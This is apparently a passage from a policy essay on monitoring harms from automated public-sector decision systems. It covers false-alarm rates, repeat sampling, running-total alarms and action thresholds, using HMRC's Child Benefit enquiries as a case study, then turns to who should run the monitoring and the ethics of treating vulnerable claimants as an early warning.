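Before warning anyone, the monitor should consider whether its finding could be due to chance. Suppose it reads 100 files at each of 100 sites, accepts an error rate of 2%, and raises an alarm wherever it finds five or more errors. A site with a true rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of reaching five by chance alone. If every site is at 2%, the monitor will raise about five false alarms per round, and almost every round will have at least one.

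A repeat sample removes most false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 sites have a true error rate of 8% and the other 90 have a rate of 2%. The monitor draws 100 new files at each site that raised an alarm and warns others only if it again finds five or more errors.

| Expected result | After one sample | After a repeat sample |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms at the ten bad sites | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| False alarms at the other 90 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
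| Share of alarms that are real | 67% | 97% |

The repeat causes the monitor to miss about one real problem per round. Reading 100 asylum files at 72 minutes each would also take one person more than three weeks. A second person should do the reading, because a checker who misunderstood the rules the first time will make the same mistakes again.

At sentinel sites, where checkers read files every week, a cumulative count works better. Suppose they normally find one error a week. Each week they add the number of errors to a running total and subtract two, never letting the total fall below zero. They raise an alarm when it reaches five. In a normal week the total falls or stays at zero. If they start finding three errors every week, the total climbs by one a week and reaches five in the fifth week, although no single week would look alarming on its own.

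The table compares this with two simpler rules, assuming that errors occur independently.

| Rule | False alarms across 100 normal sites | Average time to notice that errors have tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more errors in one week | About two a week | 3 weeks |
| Five or more errors in one week | About one every three weeks | 5 weeks |
| Running total reaches five | About one every 19 weeks | 5 weeks |

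The running total is as quick as the five-error rule and raises far fewer false alarms. The four-error rule is two weeks quicker, but someone would have to investigate about 100 false alarms a year. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden the staff who check them.

HMRC's weekly figures give an idea of how much harm a delay can do. Calls from claimants stayed at or below 10% of open enquiries until late September 2025, then rose to 13% in the week beginning 29 September and 12% the week after. An alarm set to go off above 10% would have done so in the first of those weeks. Waiting a second week for confirmation would have let HMRC open another 4,024 enquiries, about 2,450 of them into eligible families if the overall share applied. This threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and HMRC had expected calls to rise as it expanded, but it could have paused new suspensions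 while it investigated the rise.

### When to act

A simple rule is to warn or pause when the chance of recurrence (*p*), multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid (*L*), exceeds the cost of acting (*C*). The monitor should therefore act when *p* > *C*/*L*. If acting costs £200,000 and would avoid a loss of £5 million, the threshold is a 4% chance of recurrence.

The calculation should count only the loss that acting can still prevent. If half the harm will happen before anyone can respond, the avoidable loss falls to £2.5 million and the threshold rises to 8%. Cheaper responses have lower thresholds, so a letter that costs £2,000 to write and follow up is worth sending if it has at least a 0.04% chance of preventing the £5 million loss.

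The estimated chance of recurrence should also account for false alarms. Suppose a real fault would have a 5% chance of recurring at another agency. After one sample in the example above, the finding is 67% likely to be real, so the overall chance of recurrence is about 3.3%, below the 4% threshold for a pause. After a successful repeat, the overall chance rises to about 4.9%, above the threshold. The monitor should therefore send the letter immediately but recommend a pause only after a successful repeat.

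A monitor can often tell whether such a chance is clearly above or below one in 25, even though nobody can estimate it precisely. If the monitor can't tell, the monitor should look for the easiest way to settle the question, such as finding out whether the other agency stops payments before it asks questions.

Losses are easy to understate. A monitor that measured harm only by HMRC's £3,200 in compensation would never find a £200,000 response worthwhile. Estimates of the loss should include missed payments, debts, distress and time spent proving innocence, even if the agency never compensates anyone for them.

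A pause usually delays savings rather than cancelling them, so its cost is easy to overstate. Suppose HMRC had waited a week before opening the 5,240 enquiries it began in the week of 20 October. About 2,000 ineligible families would have received another week's benefit, costing roughly £92,000 if each had two children. About 3,200 eligible families would have kept their payments for that week, and many would never have lost them if HMRC had used the time to restore the payroll check. When HMRC did stop, it had more than 14,000 matches waiting.

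### Trends and the groups they hide

Repeated sampling also shows whether a problem is growing. Mengesha and colleagues sort trends into four categories based on how exposure and harm per unit of exposure change.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep watching in case the safeguards fail |
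| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed and find out why |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue what seems to be working |

Driverless cars in the United States are a less worrying case. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4.

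A trend is "unclassifiable" when the evidence is too poor. Mengesha and colleagues put wrongful arrests after face recognition searches in this group because they could not estimate how many there really were. When they did choose a category, they attached a probability, giving "mitigating" a 91% chance for driverless cars but only 59% for chatbots and self-harm.

A category describes the direction of change, not the amount of harm. The number of victims can grow even when the trend is mitigating, as happened with both the cars and the chatbots. The method also misses a sharp rise that reverses within a single period.

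National figures can hide what happens to a small group. In the Child Benefit checks, 90% of the Northern Irish claimants under enquiry were eligible. But they made up less than 4% of the cases, so leaving them out of the totals in the letter from Marks lowers the overall share who were eligible only from about 61% to 60%.

A group can even suffer more harm while the national trend improves. Suppose a system makes decisions about a million people, of whom 20,000 speak a minority language, and harms 1% of both those speakers and everyone else. A year later, it covers 900,000 people, including 18,000 from the minority. The harm rate has fallen to 0.8% for the majority but risen to 3% for the minority, so the number of minority speakers harmed has risen from 200 to 540. The national rate is now 0.84%, so the national trend is receding even though harm is concentrating in the minority.

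The monitor should therefore classify the main groups separately. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a shift from receding to concentrating may mean harm is deepening in part of the population, but the national figures in this example would never show such a shift. Separate tests bring back the problem of false alarms, since testing 20 groups at the 5% level will produce about one per round. The monitor can reduce false alarms by choosing the groups before looking at the results and taking a repeat sample before acting.

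### Who should run the monitoring

| Body | Access | Power to stop a system | Independence from the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own team | Full and immediate | Full, if managers agree | None |
| Public auditor | Legal right to public bodies' records | None, can only recommend | Strong |
| Inspectorate | Good within its field | Usually none | Varies |
| Regulator | Can often demand information | Often strong, within its field | Usually strong |
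| Independent investigation board | Can examine serious incidents | None, can only recommend | Strong |
| Journalists and campaign groups | Leaks, interviews, information requests | None | Strong |

The deployer can act fastest, but it should not be the only monitor. In mid-November 2025, after apologising to parents, HMRC told the Cabinet Office in an internal report that its data exchange with the Home Office "continues to work as expected and agreed". HMRC still expected about 64% of cases to prove ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. In the end, 39% did. HMRC may have been right that the exchange met its agreed terms, but eligible families were losing money.

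Auditors and inspectors are better placed to question such a claim, but they cannot force a department to change. HMRC accepted all of the National Audit Office's recommendations. But in 2018 the Home Office rejected the borders inspector's overall recommendation to re-establish the exit checks programme's governance structure, saying it was already dealing with the underlying problems in other ways. The inspector is also less independent than the auditor, because the Home Secretary appoints the inspector and receives the reports. Audits are not quick either. The National Audit Office published its findings about eight months after HMRC had stopped opening enquiries.

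Regulators have more power but may cover only part of a problem. In December 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office over inaccurate personal information and data breaches that risked wrongful detention at the border, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office reprimanded over data failings that risked wrongful detention*. A reprimand carries no fine, though the regulator can fine organisations and order changes in other cases. The regulator would be less able to judge whether a benefits agency had enough experienced staff.

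In American transport safety, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can enforce vehicle standards and order companies to report crashes. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents, supported by compulsory reports from organisations and voluntary reports from professionals and the public.

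They cite evidence from New York for compulsory reporting. The state's compulsory system for hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system recorded 176 from the state over a similar period. The two systems probably counted different ranges of events, which would exaggerate the gap, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

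For public agencies, the public auditor is the best choice to draw the samples and judge whether findings transfer, because it already has access to records across departments. It would need permanent staff, since occasional investigations aren't enough to monitor sentinel sites. A regulator with the power to stop a system should receive urgent findings on the same day as the deployer. Other deployers that share the cause should be told next, and the sampling frame will show which of them use the same supplier or data. Each recipient should have to reply publicly within a fixed time, say four weeks, and give reasons if it decides to do nothing. Private companies are outside most public auditors' remit, so an independent investigation board would have to do this work in the private sector.

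### Using vulnerable people as an alarm

Treating benefit claimants, asylum applicants and prisoners as an early warning for everyone else is disturbing. It can suggest that their suffering matters because safer people can learn from it. It may also give a monitor a reason to leave a faulty system running, since more victims would make the finding more certain.

In a notorious example from medical research, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 to learn how the disease progressed. It left them untreated even after penicillin had become the standard treatment, and their health suffered as a result.

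Remedy for the people already harmed must come first. An agency that wrongly stopped a family's benefits owes them the money regardless of the rule for warning others and its 4% threshold, even if the fault could never recur anywhere else. A monitor that finds a wrong decision should have it corrected at once and ask the deployer to look for other people affected by the same fault, without waiting for them to complain. While new harmful decisions are on hold, repeat samples should come from past cases.

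Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, made a similar point about HMRC. He praised the travel data pilot but said that innovation "must not come at the expense of families" (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*). Monitoring should not come at the expense of the people it affects either.

Remedy does not fully answer the objection, because a budget built around warnings would still favour settings whose failures might spread. A parole score used in one state may never affect anyone outside its prisons, yet a mistake can keep someone locked up for years longer. The monitor should reserve part of its sample for settings like that, even if others can learn little from them. It should also give affected people a say in which harms to look for and how heavily to weigh them, since they are likely to know about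 losses that officials would leave out.
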